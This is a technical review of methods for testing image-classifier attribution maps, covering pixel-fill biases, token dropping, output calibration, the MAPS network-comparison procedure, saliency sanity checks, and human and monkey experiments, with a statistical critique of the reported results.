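Jain and colleagues instead retrained on images with a random half of the patches removed. Random gaps contain no information about the class, and one retrained network can be used to test every attribution method. The retrained ResNet-50 kept its predicted labels through the removal of many more patches, while retraining made little difference to ViT-S with dropped tokens. Researchers using this approach should also compute the attribution maps on the retrained network, so that the maps come from the model being tested. The results then apply to that network, not the original.

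#### Noisy linear imputation

ROAD ("remove and debias"), which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the values that replace removed pixels and leaves the network unchanged. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side with it and 1/12 for each of the four at the corners. Some of the neighbours may be missing too, so the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. In a single row of pixels, for example, two gaps between values of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.4 and 0.6. The program then adds a little noise, because a smooth area would reveal where the gaps were.

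This removes most of the sharp edges and makes the outline of the mask harder to detect. It also avoids retraining, and Rong and colleagues report that this takes up to 99% less computation than the older approach.

The drawback is that interpolation can restore part of what the mask removed, and how much depends on the layout of the visible pixels. If 10% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph are visible and evenly spaced, they form a thumbnail of the whole scene, about 71 by 71, which interpolation in effect enlarges. The same number of pixels in a single square show only a 71 by 71 crop, and interpolation can't recover what lies outside it.

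Trędowicz and colleagues tested both layouts on 100 photographs, keeping 10% of the pixels and filling in the rest with ROAD. They computed the integrated gradients and the optimised masks on the network that classified the images. The table gives the average probability of the correct class, in percent.

| Visible 10% | ViT-S/16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Square in the centre | 13.5 | 17.4 |
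| Random scattered pixels | 51.6 | 43.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.3 | 47.1 |
| Trędowicz and colleagues' masks | 58.8 | 67.7 |

On ViT-S/16, with fewer than 20% of the pixels visible, random pixels did far better than those chosen by integrated gradients, which scored 28.3%. With 20% visible, integrated gradients scored 74.9% and random pixels scored 66.1%. A researcher who tested only the smaller budget, without a random control, might take 28.3% as moderate support for the map.

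Gupta and colleagues found the opposite effect of layout when using grey fill. A map that marked the centre of every photograph scored much higher on insertion than a random map. The networks and measures differ, but the reversal is plausible because grey fill destroys the context that scattered pixels need, while interpolation rebuilds it. Grey fill is therefore likely to favour occlusion's blocks, and ROAD is likely to favour saliency's points. Averaging both maps over the same blocks before masking, as described earlier, removes this bias.

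#### Replacing the background with another one

Some datasets allow a more realistic replacement. Waterbirds contains birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and UrbanCars also combines separate objects and scenes. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) uses this to make pairs of images in which the bird or car stays fixed while the background or an accompanying object changes. Pairs in which the editing failed or left obvious traces are discarded.

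Replacing a whole background or object avoids a flat fill that could confuse the network. But the method requires a dataset with separable parts, and it removes whole regions instead of the pixels above a percentile cutoff. The new background can also affect the score. If a researcher replaces water with forest, the score for "waterbird" may fall because the water is gone or because the network associates forest with land birds.

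#### Dropping tokens

Dropping tokens from a vision transformer preserves the positions of the remaining patches, because each token includes information about its patch's position. This requires access to the network's internals but no retraining, and each run is faster because the network processes fewer tokens.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) use the same technique to make attribution maps in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. They drop one of the 196 tokens at a time and record how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls. This is occlusion without a patch colour, so it avoids the mismatch between the patch colour and the fill. It takes 197 runs per image, one with all the tokens and one for each token dropped.

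Kang and colleagues also show eight masked photographs that vision transformers classify correctly when the hidden tokens are dropped. ResNet-50 gets all eight wrong, mistaking a panda for a soccer ball, a corgi for a doormat and a brambling (a kind of finch) for a crossword puzzle. These are chosen examples, and the paper gives no error rates for a larger set.

Kang and colleagues argue that an image with a missing token remains within the network's natural range of input, which is plausible when one token out of 196 is missing. But a positive masked image with a budget of 5% keeps only about ten tokens. For a network that has always received the full set, this may be as unusual an input as grey fill. Sridhar and colleagues tested a related method that excludes the hidden patches from a vision transformer's attention calculations. On one set of medical images, it reduced the measure of bias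 only from 0.170 to 0.150. So although the bias nearly disappeared in Jain and colleagues' ImageNet study, it may not do so on other data.

Token dropping also works only for whole patches, which suits occlusion much better than saliency. If a random 5% of the pixels are visible, the chance that a patch of 256 pixels contains none of them is 0.95²⁵⁶, or about two in a million. Nearly every patch would therefore have to stay, with fill around its visible pixels. To drop tokens using a saliency map, a researcher would first have to average the scores within each patch. Convolutional networks can't use the technique because they need a complete grid of pixels.

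#### Calibrating the output

Sridhar and colleagues leave both the image and the network unchanged and correct the class scores. Their method, MCal, takes the network's scores z for a masked image and computes

R(z) = Wz + b

The method trains only the matrix W and the vector b. It adjusts them so that the corrected label for a masked image matches the network's label for the intact image as often as possible. If a fill adds two points to the score for "crossword puzzle" on every image, for example, the calibrator can subtract them. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate calibrator for each fraction of patches hidden, because the bias grows as more of the image is hidden.

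MCal was tested on medical data, including brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue. On one of the three image sets, it reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, while filling the gaps with the average colour reduced it only to 0.097. Retraining did better on the brain scans, with a bias of 0.0007. MCal did better than retraining on some other data, but this advantage seems to depend on having many calibrators, since a single one typically did worse than retraining.

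Calibration is easier with few classes because it has m² + m parameters for m classes. That is 20 parameters for the four classes of brain scan and about a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With a million parameters, it can overfit unless the researcher has a large set of masked images or uses a simpler matrix.

The calibrator's only input is the class scores, which is a more serious problem for masked-image tests. Two masked images with identical scores get the same correction, even if one has lost the evidence for its class and the other has been disrupted by the fill. The calibrator is also trained to restore the original label whether or not the evidence for it is still visible. If a negative masked image hides the whole tumour, the network should stop predicting "tumor", but the calibrator is trained to bring that prediction back. Because it is trained on randomly placed gaps,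 its correction may also not suit gaps that follow the outline of an object.

#### Random masks and several fills

Random masks help to estimate the distortion, though they don't remove it. They have the same visible area as the real masks and are made of single pixels for saliency and blocks for occlusion. The quantity to report is the difference in score between the real and random masks, because the fill's effect cancels out if it disrupts both equally.

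Real and random masks may not have equal effects, however. Real masks tend to follow edges and objects, so their boundaries cross different parts of the photograph, and random masks don't form object outlines, such as that of a dog. Masks borrowed from other photographs have realistic shapes but are unrelated to the image being masked, so they make a useful additional control. Both controls only require more runs of the network. In the MAPS study, a single network's maps produce 28,800 positive masked images, so using 20 random masks for each real one would require 576,000 control images.

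Another easy precaution is to repeat the test with several fills. If saliency does better than occlusion with grey, blurred and interpolated fills, the result is less likely to depend on any one of them. If the ranking changes, the researcher should report the results for each fill, since averaging them would hide the disagreement. Agreement between similar fills is weaker evidence, because black, grey and white, for example, all leave sharp edges and the same outline.

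### What the remedies leave unresolved

Each remedy makes an assumption about what a network should output when part of an image is missing, but an ordinary classifier has no correct output in that case. S*(v), the score based only on the visible pixels, can mean at least two things. It can be the score from a network that ignores the hidden area, which dropping tokens is meant to approximate. It can also be the average score over all plausible ways to fill in the hidden area, which is closer to what realistic fills are meant to approximate.

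The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose that a positive masked image shows only a collar and lead. Alone, these pixels might give a "dog" score of 2. But if 90% of the photographs with such a collar also contain a dog and score 10, and the rest score 0, the average is 9. By the first definition, the visible pixels are far from sufficient for the network to recognise a dog, and by the second they are almost sufficient. A better fill cannot settle which definition is right, because they measure different things.

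## Using shared masked images to compare two models

When two networks classify the same masked image, both receive an input with the same pixels removed and the same fill in their place. Muzellec and colleagues use this to compare systems without attribution maps from both. They argue that if two systems rely on the same pixels, masks made from one system's maps should cause both to succeed or fail on the same photographs. For example, both should recognise a dog when the mask keeps its decisive part, and both should fail to recognise a chair when the mask hides its decisive part.

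In MAPS, the reference model supplies the maps and masks. The target only has to classify the masked images, so it can be a person or a monkey. Since nobody can check the result against a person's attribution map, Muzellec and colleagues first tested the method on pairs of networks, for which they could compute both sets of maps. The earlier abstract by Alghetaa and colleagues swaps the names, so the "target" supplies the masks and the "reference" stands in for a human.

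### The procedure

The method scores each photograph by the probability, introduced earlier, that a network prefers the correct category to a wrong one. Al-Ghetaa calculates it as

p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(wrong))

The image-level accuracy is the average of a network's scores against the nine wrong categories. Suppose a network gives an elephant photograph a probability of 0.6 for "elephant", 0.2 for "bear" and 0.025 for each of the other eight categories. It scores 0.75 against "bear" and 0.96 against each of the other eight, so its image-level accuracy is 0.94.

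For one target network, the procedure is:

1. Measure the image-level accuracy of every network on the original, unmasked photographs.
2. Choose as the reference the network whose accuracies have the highest Spearman correlation with the target's. This correlation compares ranks, so it is high when two networks find the same photographs easy and the same ones hard.
3. Compute the reference's maps with each attribution method, and make positive masked images from them at each cutoff.
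4. Run both networks on these images and correlate their image-level accuracies, separately for each method and cutoff.
5. Compute the target's own maps, and measure how similar they are to the reference's under each method.
6. At each cutoff, compare the order of the methods by behavioural correlation with their order by direct similarity, using another Spearman correlation.

Steps 5 and 6 validate the method and are possible only when the target is a network. For a given attribution method, the direct similarity is

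(1/N) Σᵢ 1 / (‖Aᵢ − Bᵢ‖ + ε)

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the reference's and the target's maps of photograph i, the bars denote the L2 distance, and ε is 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero.

Here is an invented example of step 6 with four methods at one cutoff:

| Method | Direct similarity | Behavioural correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.040 (1st) | 0.75 (1st) |
| B | 0.031 (2nd) | 0.69 (3rd) |
| C | 0.028 (3rd) | 0.71 (2nd) |
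| D | 0.015 (4th) | 0.62 (4th) |

The two rankings differ only in the order of B and C, and their Spearman correlation is 0.8. A researcher with only the behavioural column would still know that method A gave the two networks the most similar maps and method D the least similar.

### Results with pairs of networks

Muzellec and colleagues ran the procedure with their eleven networks, twelve attribution methods and twelve cutoffs on 200 COCO photographs, 20 from each of ten categories. They retrained the last layer with five passes over 1,400 other photographs. The networks ranged from AlexNet to vision transformers, and one learned its features without labels. The networks differ in architecture, but they learned most of their features from ImageNet, so they may have more in common than eleven independently developed systems would.

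VGG19 was the best-matching reference for ResNet-50, with a correlation of 0.74 on unmasked photographs. With this reference, the agreement between ranking the methods by behaviour and ranking them by direct similarity was 0.70. Muzellec and colleagues report that the behavioural ranking reproduced the direct ranking for most of the networks. The 2024 abstract also reports an agreement of about 0.7, using ten methods and masks from six networks.

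A method can rank very differently in two orders whose agreement is 0.70. For twelve methods without ties, this agreement corresponds to a sum of squared rank differences of about 86, so a method's rank typically differs by two to three places between the orders. This level of agreement is enough to distinguish the top of the list from the bottom, but not to distinguish neighbouring methods.

Muzellec and colleagues also averaged the behavioural correlations over all pairs of networks to rank the methods. SmoothGrad came first with 0.73 and deconvolution last with 0.66. From highest to lowest, the full order was:

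1. SmoothGrad
2. Input × gradient
3. Integrated gradients
4. Input × gradient averaged over noisy copies
5. Guided backpropagation
6. Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients computed from several baseline images
7. Saliency
8. Occlusion
9. Feature permutation
10. Feature ablation
11. Deconvolution averaged over noisy copies
12. Deconvolution

Saliency ranks one place above occlusion. The scores in the list span only 0.07, so neighbouring methods differ by about 0.006 on average, while a single correlation of 0.73 across 80 photographs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.82. The comparison between methods is more precise than that, because it averages over pairs of networks and uses the same photographs for every method. Even so, saliency's lead is very weak evidence that it describes the networks better than occlusion does.

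A separate comparison supports the difference between SmoothGrad, in first place, and deconvolution, in last. For each pair of networks and each cutoff, Muzellec and colleagues correlated behaviour on the masked images with behaviour on the unmasked photographs. The correlation was higher with SmoothGrad's masks than with deconvolution's (p < 0.001). The p-value is probably too small, because the test treats results from neighbouring cutoffs as separate observations even though the masked images share most of their visible pixels.

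### Weaker agreement from negative masked images

Alghetaa and colleagues also ran the procedure with negative masked images, but the results agreed less well with the direct comparison than those from positive masked images. In his thesis, Al-Ghetaa reports the same result for all six networks: AlexNet, ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet, SimCLR and a vision transformer. The team therefore used only positive masked images in the human study.

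One likely reason is that negative images from different methods are hard to tell apart. Al-Ghetaa eventually chose the 85th percentile by judging from the positive images which cutoff preserved enough context. At that cutoff, each negative image shows 85% of the photograph, so any two methods' negative images share at least 70% of it. Their positive images show 15% each and may share no pixels. If the negative images are nearly the same under every method, the behavioural correlations will be too, and chance will largely determine their order.

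Suppose that the true correlations vary between methods with a standard deviation of s, and that measurement adds noise with a standard deviation of e. Even if the true order matches the direct order perfectly, the measured agreement will be only about

√(s² / (s² + e²))

When s and the noise e are both 0.05, this is 0.71. If negative images reduce s to 0.01 and e stays the same, it falls to 0.20. Weak agreement would then be poor evidence about whether the networks need the same pixels.

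A second possible reason is that the negative image removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, so each network has to rely on other features it has learned. Two networks may both rely mainly on a dog's head, but when the head is masked, one may use the legs and the other the lead. Their maps would be similar, but their responses to the negative images would differ.

Silhouettes could also contribute, since some networks may be better than others at recognising a dog-shaped area of grey. But the general pattern of results persisted when Al-Ghetaa replaced the grey with a phase-scrambled background, so plain grey silhouettes are unlikely to be the main cause.

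Comparing the two kinds of image at the 50th percentile would help separate these explanations, because both then show half of the photograph. If agreement were still lower on the negative images, their larger visible area could not be the reason. Leaving out the negative images made the human experiment smaller, but it also removed the only test of whether the top-ranked pixels are necessary.

### The choice of cutoff and photographs

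For each target, Muzellec and colleagues report the agreement at whichever of the twelve cutoffs gives the highest value. Choosing the highest value raises the result even when the two rankings are unrelated. The Spearman correlation between unrelated rankings of twelve methods averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√11, or 0.30. The highest of twelve independent correlations averages about 0.49. The cutoffs are not independent, because their masks overlap. If they amount to only four independent tries, the highest correlation averages about 0.31. The 0.70 for ResNet-50 is above both averages, but the fair baseline is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5 rather than zero.

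Muzellec and colleagues conclude from the maximum only that behaviour closely tracks the similarity of the maps for at least one cutoff. That is useful only if a researcher can find that cutoff. With a human target, there are no human maps to compare with, so nobody can tell which cutoff is right. The best cutoff may also differ between pairs of networks. Choosing the cutoff on one set of photographs, or averaging over all twelve cutoffs, would give a better estimate of how well the method works in practice.

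They set aside the 40 photographs meant for the human experiments and randomly divided the other 160 into two halves of 80, repeating the split 20 times. Each time, they used one half to choose the references and the best and worst methods, and the other half for evaluation. Without this separation, a reference could look well matched partly because of chance features of the photographs used to select it.

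But the separation is incomplete if they averaged over all 20 splits before choosing, as they describe for the references. Nearly every photograph falls into the selection half of at least one split, so the choice depends on photographs that also appear in the evaluation halves. The effect is probably small because each target has only ten candidate references. The 40 photographs they set aside don't have this problem.

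#### How the maps' scale affects direct similarity

The methods' different numeric ranges can also distort direct similarity. If two methods' maps are equally well correlated between the networks, but the second method's scores are ten times smaller, its direct similarity is ten times higher. Muzellec and colleagues z-scored the maps when they tested how far the methods disagree, but they do not mention this step in their definition of direct similarity. If they skipped it, the methods' ranking partly reflects the scale of their scores.

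Averaging the inverse distances also gives a lot of weight to a few very similar maps. If one method has distances of 1 and 100 on two photographs, its average inverse is 0.505. A method with distances of 2 and 2 scores 0.5 and ranks below it. Alghetaa and colleagues averaged the distances first and then took the inverse, which gives 0.02 and 0.5 and reverses the order. The standard used to test MAPS therefore depends on whether the distances are averaged before or after inverting, which is unrelated to what the networks use.

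### Photographs that are hard for every network

Two networks may agree on masked images because some photographs are difficult for any classifier. A small chair in a dark corner, for example, is hard to recognise under almost any mask. MAPS makes such agreement likely because it chooses a reference model that finds the same photographs easy and hard as the target model does. ResNet-50 and VGG19 had a correlation of 0.74 on the unmasked images, and their average correlations on masked images were no higher, at 0.66 to 0.73.

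A partial correlation can remove this shared difficulty. Let r be the correlation between the two networks on masked images, and suppose that each network's accuracy on those images correlates at a with the photographs' difficulty when unmasked. The correlation that remains after accounting for difficulty is

(r − a²) / (1 − a²)

SmoothGrad's masks preserve the original pattern better than deconvolution's, so *a* should be higher for SmoothGrad. If *a* were 0.6 for SmoothGrad and 0.4 for deconvolution, the remaining correlations would be 0.58 and 0.60. These values of *a* are invented, but they show that a lead of 0.07 could come entirely from shared difficulty.

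Even when the networks' agreement depends on the mask, they may normally rely on different pixels. Suppose the reference recognises dogs by their heads, while the target usually relies on the legs but can also recognise a head. Masks made from the reference's maps show heads, so both networks succeed. Masks made from the target's maps would show legs, and the reference would fail. Researchers can swap the roles like this for any two networks, but not when the target is a person.

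Shared difficulty could produce a high correlation under all twelve attribution methods, but because every method uses the same photographs, it does not explain why the behavioural order matches the direct order. That match requires the methods to differ in some way that affects both the similarity of the maps and the networks' responses to the masks. This would happen if the networks shared a strategy that some methods capture better than others, or if some methods tended to copy the photograph.

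### Maps that trace the photograph

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, so it produces the same map of a photograph for every reference and target. The L2 distance between the two maps is zero, and with ε at 10⁻⁸ the direct similarity is 100 million, which would rank the edge detector first among any set of attribution methods. Its masks might also produce a high behavioural correlation, since they keep the outlines of objects and most networks can use outlines. MAPS could then rank the edge detector highly on both measures, although its map contains no information about either network.

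Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some attribution methods produce similar maps even for very different networks. They used two randomisation tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised each layer on its own. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that hardly changes in these tests cannot explain what a network has learned.

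"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran the first test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and both tests on smaller networks for images of digits and clothing. Saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

Input × gradient and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In their maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but it stayed high when they took absolute values. For MAPS, Muzellec and colleagues take absolute values before ranking the pixels, and so discard the signs, which were the part of the map that responded most clearly to the network's weights.

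The bird remains visible because each gradient is multiplied by the pixel's value. In MAPS, zero represents ImageNet's average colour, so a pixel close to that colour has a value near zero. Suppose one pixel has a value of 0.1 and another has a value of 2, and their gradients are random and similar in size. The second pixel's score will typically be 20 times as large, whatever the network has learned.

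Edges can also appear in plain gradients. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one layer, which applies a filter of 3 by 3 weights across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1, w is the filter, and a is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. In an area of uniform brightness, all the units are in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout. Near an edge, some units are active and others are not, so the gradient changes. The edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

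The table compares these results with the order in MAPS for the five methods that appear in both studies.

| Place in MAPS | Method | Effect of randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SmoothGrad | The map changes substantially |
| 2 | Input × gradient | The signs change, but the photograph's structure remains |
| 3 | Integrated gradients | The signs change, but the photograph's structure remains |
| 5 | Guided backpropagation | The map hardly changes |
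| 7 | Saliency | The map changes substantially |

Three methods whose maps retain the photograph's structure rank above saliency, which passed the tests. But the MAPS ranking does not depend only on how much of that structure a map retains. SmoothGrad ranks first, and its maps changed substantially in the test with shuffled labels. Deconvolution ranks last, although Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues in which it partly reconstructs the input image, as guided backpropagation does.

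#### Later work on the randomisation tests

Later researchers disputed some of these verdicts. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images that contain more than one object, such as a shape and a digit. One network was trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both saliency and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of an untrained network, so guided backpropagation passed these tests. In an image with a single object, a correct map and a map that only traces the image may look much the same, which could explain why guided backpropagation failed the original tests.

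*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) adds that a method can fail because the test discards meaningful signs, or because of the particular task and network. The point about signs is a fair defence of integrated gradients, but not of MAPS, which also discards the signs.

Neither paper rejects the principle that a map should depend on the network it is supposed to explain. Researchers still use the tests. For example, *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that maps from a new method, WAM, became less like the originals as more layers of a ResNet-18 were randomised. But passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change whenever the weights change and still mark the wrong pixels.

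Randomisation could also provide a control for MAPS. A researcher would randomise a copy of the reference network, make masks from the copy's attribution maps, and show the masked images to the trained reference and the trained target. If the two networks' accuracies correlated as strongly on these masks as on the real ones, the agreement could not be due to anything the reference had learned. Adding an edge detector as a thirteenth method would take even less computation, because its masks are the same for every pair of networks.

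## What people and monkeys recognise in the masked images

People have no attribution maps to check MAPS against, so Muzellec and colleagues compared its masked images with ones made by the Bubbles method.

### The Bubbles method

Gosselin and Schyns introduced the Bubbles method in 2001. An experimenter covers a photograph, opens small windows in the cover at random, and asks a viewer to identify the object. After many trials with different windows, the areas that tend to be visible when viewers answer correctly count as important.

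Muzellec and colleagues made 50 masks for each photograph, each with 20 round openings on a grey background. An opening is clear in the centre and fades outwards, following a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 20 pixels. If bₖ is how far opening k reveals a pixel, from 0 to 1, the pixel's visibility is

1 − Πₖ (1 − bₖ)

Two openings that each reveal a pixel by half therefore give it a visibility of 0.75.

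They then added up the 50 masks, giving more weight to those with above-average accuracy and little or none to the rest. Suppose four masks produced accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, which average 0.7. If each mask's weight is its accuracy minus the average, or zero if that is negative, the weights are 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0. A pixel visible only in the first and third masks scores 0.2, and one visible only in the second and third scores 0.1. Keeping the top-scoring pixels gives a masked image based on human answers instead of a network's gradients.

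The method needs a lot of data. Muzellec and colleagues collected about 36,000 trials for 40 photographs, or 900 per photograph. They put the number of masked pictures at about 10,000, although 50 masks for each of 40 photographs would make only 2,000. They say MAPS needs only about 4,000 trials, all on unmasked photographs.

Al-Ghetaa, citing a 2004 paper by Murray and Gold, objects that Bubbles can miss how features work together. Suppose that a dog's head and legs are each visible in half of the masks, independently, and that a viewer who doesn't recognise the dog guesses right half the time. A viewer who needs both parts is right 75% of the time when the head is visible and 50% when it is hidden. A viewer who needs only one part is right 100% and 75% of the time. Showing the head raises both viewers' accuracy by 25 percentage points, and so does showing the legs, so their importance maps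 look the same even though one viewer needs both parts and the other needs only one.

### Accuracy and consistency in people

In the main human experiment, 56 people recruited online saw images masked using ConvNeXt's maps. Muzellec and colleagues chose this network because its accuracies on unmasked photographs best matched people's. They made one set of masks with SmoothGrad and another with deconvolution, which ranked highest and lowest in their tests on networks. People did not see masks made with plain saliency or occlusion.

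Each trial showed a masked image for 100 milliseconds, then a grey screen for another 100 milliseconds, then two objects to choose from, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Other groups saw the same 40 photographs unmasked, masked with Bubbles, or cut out by hand so that only the object remained on a grey background.

The researchers measured accuracy and consistency. Consistency is the correlation, across photographs, between people's accuracy on the masked and unmasked versions. It is high if the photographs that people find hard when unmasked are also hard when masked.

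People recognised the cut-out objects with an accuracy of 0.93, but consistency was only 0.38, compared with 0.56 for Bubbles. Cutting out the object can make recognition easier overall while changing which photographs are hard. A chair in a cluttered room may become easier to recognise on plain grey, while a plane that people recognise partly from the sky may become harder. High accuracy on masked images therefore doesn't show that the mask captures how people normally decide.

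Random variation in people's answers doesn't fully explain the low correlation. Muzellec and colleagues report a reliability above 0.8 for every dataset, so without this variation the correlation would be at most about 0.48 instead of 0.38. The choice of photographs adds uncertainty. With 40 photographs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.08 to 0.62 for the cut-out objects and 0.30 to 0.74 for Bubbles. The contrast is plausible, but a different set of photographs might not reproduce it.

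With SmoothGrad masks, accuracy was lowest at a budget of 5% of the pixels, where it was 0.84. If people either recognise the object or guess, they recognised about 68% of the images at that budget. Consistency was lowest at 10%, where it was 0.40. With deconvolution masks, accuracy and consistency fell faster as the budget shrank.

The SmoothGrad result is less impressive when compared with the result for the cut-out objects. The cut-out images probably showed about 9% of the pixels, and their consistency was 0.38. SmoothGrad's consistency was 0.40 at 10%, the closest percentage tested. If 0.38 means that the cut-out objects fail to capture human strategy, 0.40 at almost the same visible area is hardly evidence that SmoothGrad captures it.

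Larger budgets give higher consistency because they leave more of the image visible. A mask that hides nothing would have near-perfect consistency, even though it would explain nothing. Here too, showing people random masks would measure how much of the consistency comes from the visible area alone, but Muzellec and colleagues don't describe doing this.

#### Repeated views of the same photograph

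People recognised SmoothGrad masks more often than Bubbles masks at all six budgets, but they may have had more chances to learn the photographs. Muzellec and colleagues report 8,640 trials with 56 participants, or about 154 each, using 40 photographs. Each participant therefore saw each photograph nearly four times on average. The total number of trials may be higher, because 8,640 equals 36 responses to each of the 40 photographs at six budgets, which covers only one of the two attribution methods.

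They also write that each participant saw each image only once. This is possible only if every masked version counts as a separate image. Someone who has already recognised a dog with half the photograph visible may recognise it again when only 5% is visible.

For Bubbles, the researchers ran a separate experiment at each of seven visibility levels. The participant counts add up to 143, with 9,960 trials in total, so on average each participant saw each photograph fewer than two times in an experiment. Memory could therefore have helped recognition more with the SmoothGrad masks than with the Bubbles masks. Assigning each participant only one version of each photograph would remove this difference.

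### Monkeys and neural recordings

The two adult male macaques in the MAPS study did the same object recognition task, but only on unmasked photographs. They responded by touching one of two objects on a screen. Their pattern of accuracy across the 40 photographs correlated at 0.79 with people's.

Muzellec and colleagues showed the masked images to a network instead. They used the network that best matched the monkeys, a ResNet-50 that had learned its features without labels. Its accuracies on masked images correlated more strongly with the monkeys' accuracies on the original photographs when the masks came from SmoothGrad than when they came from deconvolution. In one caption they name the network as ConvNeXt, which conflicts with the main text.

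They also recorded from electrodes in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in object recognition, and averaged the activity from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each photograph appeared. They describe the comparison with the network in two ways. In the methods, they say they used linear regression to predict each neuron's response to an unmasked photograph from the network's activity on a masked version of it. In the results, they say they correlated the network's behaviour with that of a decoder, a program that identifies the object from the neural responses. In both descriptions, the monkeys saw only unmasked photographs.

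SmoothGrad masks preserved the match with the neurons over a wide range of budgets, while deconvolution masks lost it quickly. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the best explanations reflect the computations of the primate brain. A simpler explanation of this result is that SmoothGrad masks disrupt the network less. If the network's activity on complete photographs predicts a neuron's responses well, any mask that barely changes this activity will preserve the prediction, whatever part of the photograph the neuron depends on.

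To find out which parts of an image monkeys use, researchers would have to show them the masked images. If the neurons responded to a SmoothGrad mask much as they did to the whole photograph, and their response to a random mask of the same size was less similar, that would be direct evidence that the neurons depend on the pixels SmoothGrad selected.

### The strength of the statistical evidence

Most of the conclusions about people and monkeys are based on six tests. The p-values in the last two columns are calculated from the test statistics that Muzellec and colleagues report. "Match with people" means the correlation with people's accuracy on unmasked photographs.

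| Comparison | Test statistic | Reported p | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy: SmoothGrad and Bubbles | Rank sum of 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| People's consistency: SmoothGrad and Bubbles | t(5) = 1.746 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Match with people: ConvNeXt on SmoothGrad masks and Bubbles | t(5) = 0.432 | 0.684 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Match with people: ConvNeXt on SmoothGrad and deconvolution masks | t(5) = 1.888 | 0.009 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
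| Match with monkeys: SmoothGrad and deconvolution masks | t(5) = 2.79 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| Match with neurons: SmoothGrad and deconvolution masks | t(5) = 2.91 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.033 |

The fourth row contains an error. A t of 1.888 with five degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.06 in a one-sided test and 0.12 in a two-sided one, not the printed 0.009. The revised preprint, posted a day after the first version, has the same figure. Either the t or the p may be a misprint, but as printed they don't support the claim that ConvNeXt with SmoothGrad matches people significantly better than ConvNeXt with deconvolution.

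SmoothGrad masks significantly outperform Bubbles only on accuracy. The difference in consistency, shown in the second row, does not reach the usual threshold of 0.05 even in a one-sided test, yet the paper describes SmoothGrad masks as outperforming Bubbles on both measures.

Five degrees of freedom means that each test compares six pairs of values, one pair for each cutoff. As in the comparison of networks, the test treats the cutoffs as independent, although they share photographs and pixels. If the chance errors at any two cutoffs correlate at 0.5, the test overstates t by a factor of

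√[(1 + 5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)] = √7 ≈ 2.6

The monkey result of 2.79 would then give a t of only about 1.05. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, since the paper doesn't report the actual value. A better test would resample the photographs, recompute all six correlations each time, and check how often SmoothGrad still comes out ahead.

The margins of error have a similar problem. Muzellec and colleagues give the minimum consistency of SmoothGrad masks as 0.40 ± 0.05, but a correlation of 0.40 across 40 photographs has a standard error of about 0.13. The ±0.05 presumably covers only the variation in people's answers to these particular photographs.

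#### The claim that MAPS can replace Bubbles

The third row supports the paper's main practical claim. Muzellec and colleagues found no significant difference between Bubbles masks and ConvNeXt with SmoothGrad masks in how well they matched people's accuracy on unmasked photographs. They conclude that MAPS recovers equivalent strategies and that researchers don't need the tens of thousands of trials that Bubbles requires.

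But a non-significant difference is not evidence of equivalence, particularly with only six pairs. With a t of 0.432, the 95% confidence interval extends about six times the observed difference to either side of it. If the observed difference were 0.02, for example, the interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.14. To claim equivalence, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference that doesn't matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero.

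The comparison also tests a network's responses to masked images against people's. Muzellec and colleagues chose ConvNeXt because it already matched people on complete photographs, so the two should still partly agree under any mask that doesn't disrupt the network much. Bubbles didn't have this advantage, because its importance maps came from people's answers to partly hidden pictures.

### The change from the 2024 result

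In their 2024 conference abstract, Alghetaa and colleagues identified a different network, VGG-16, as the best match for people. With SmoothGrad, it had the highest correlation with human behaviour, 0.45. Al-Ghetaa describes the experiment in his thesis. He combined seven networks with ten attribution methods to make 70 sets of masked images from the same 50 photographs, keeping the top 15% of pixels in each image.

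The thesis reports 100 participants and about 35,000 trials, or only about ten responses for each of the 3,500 masked images. The abstract gives a pooled total of 300 people. Al-Ghetaa notes that VGG-16 came close to the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that the variability of human answers allows. With so few responses per image, that ceiling is low and therefore easier to approach.

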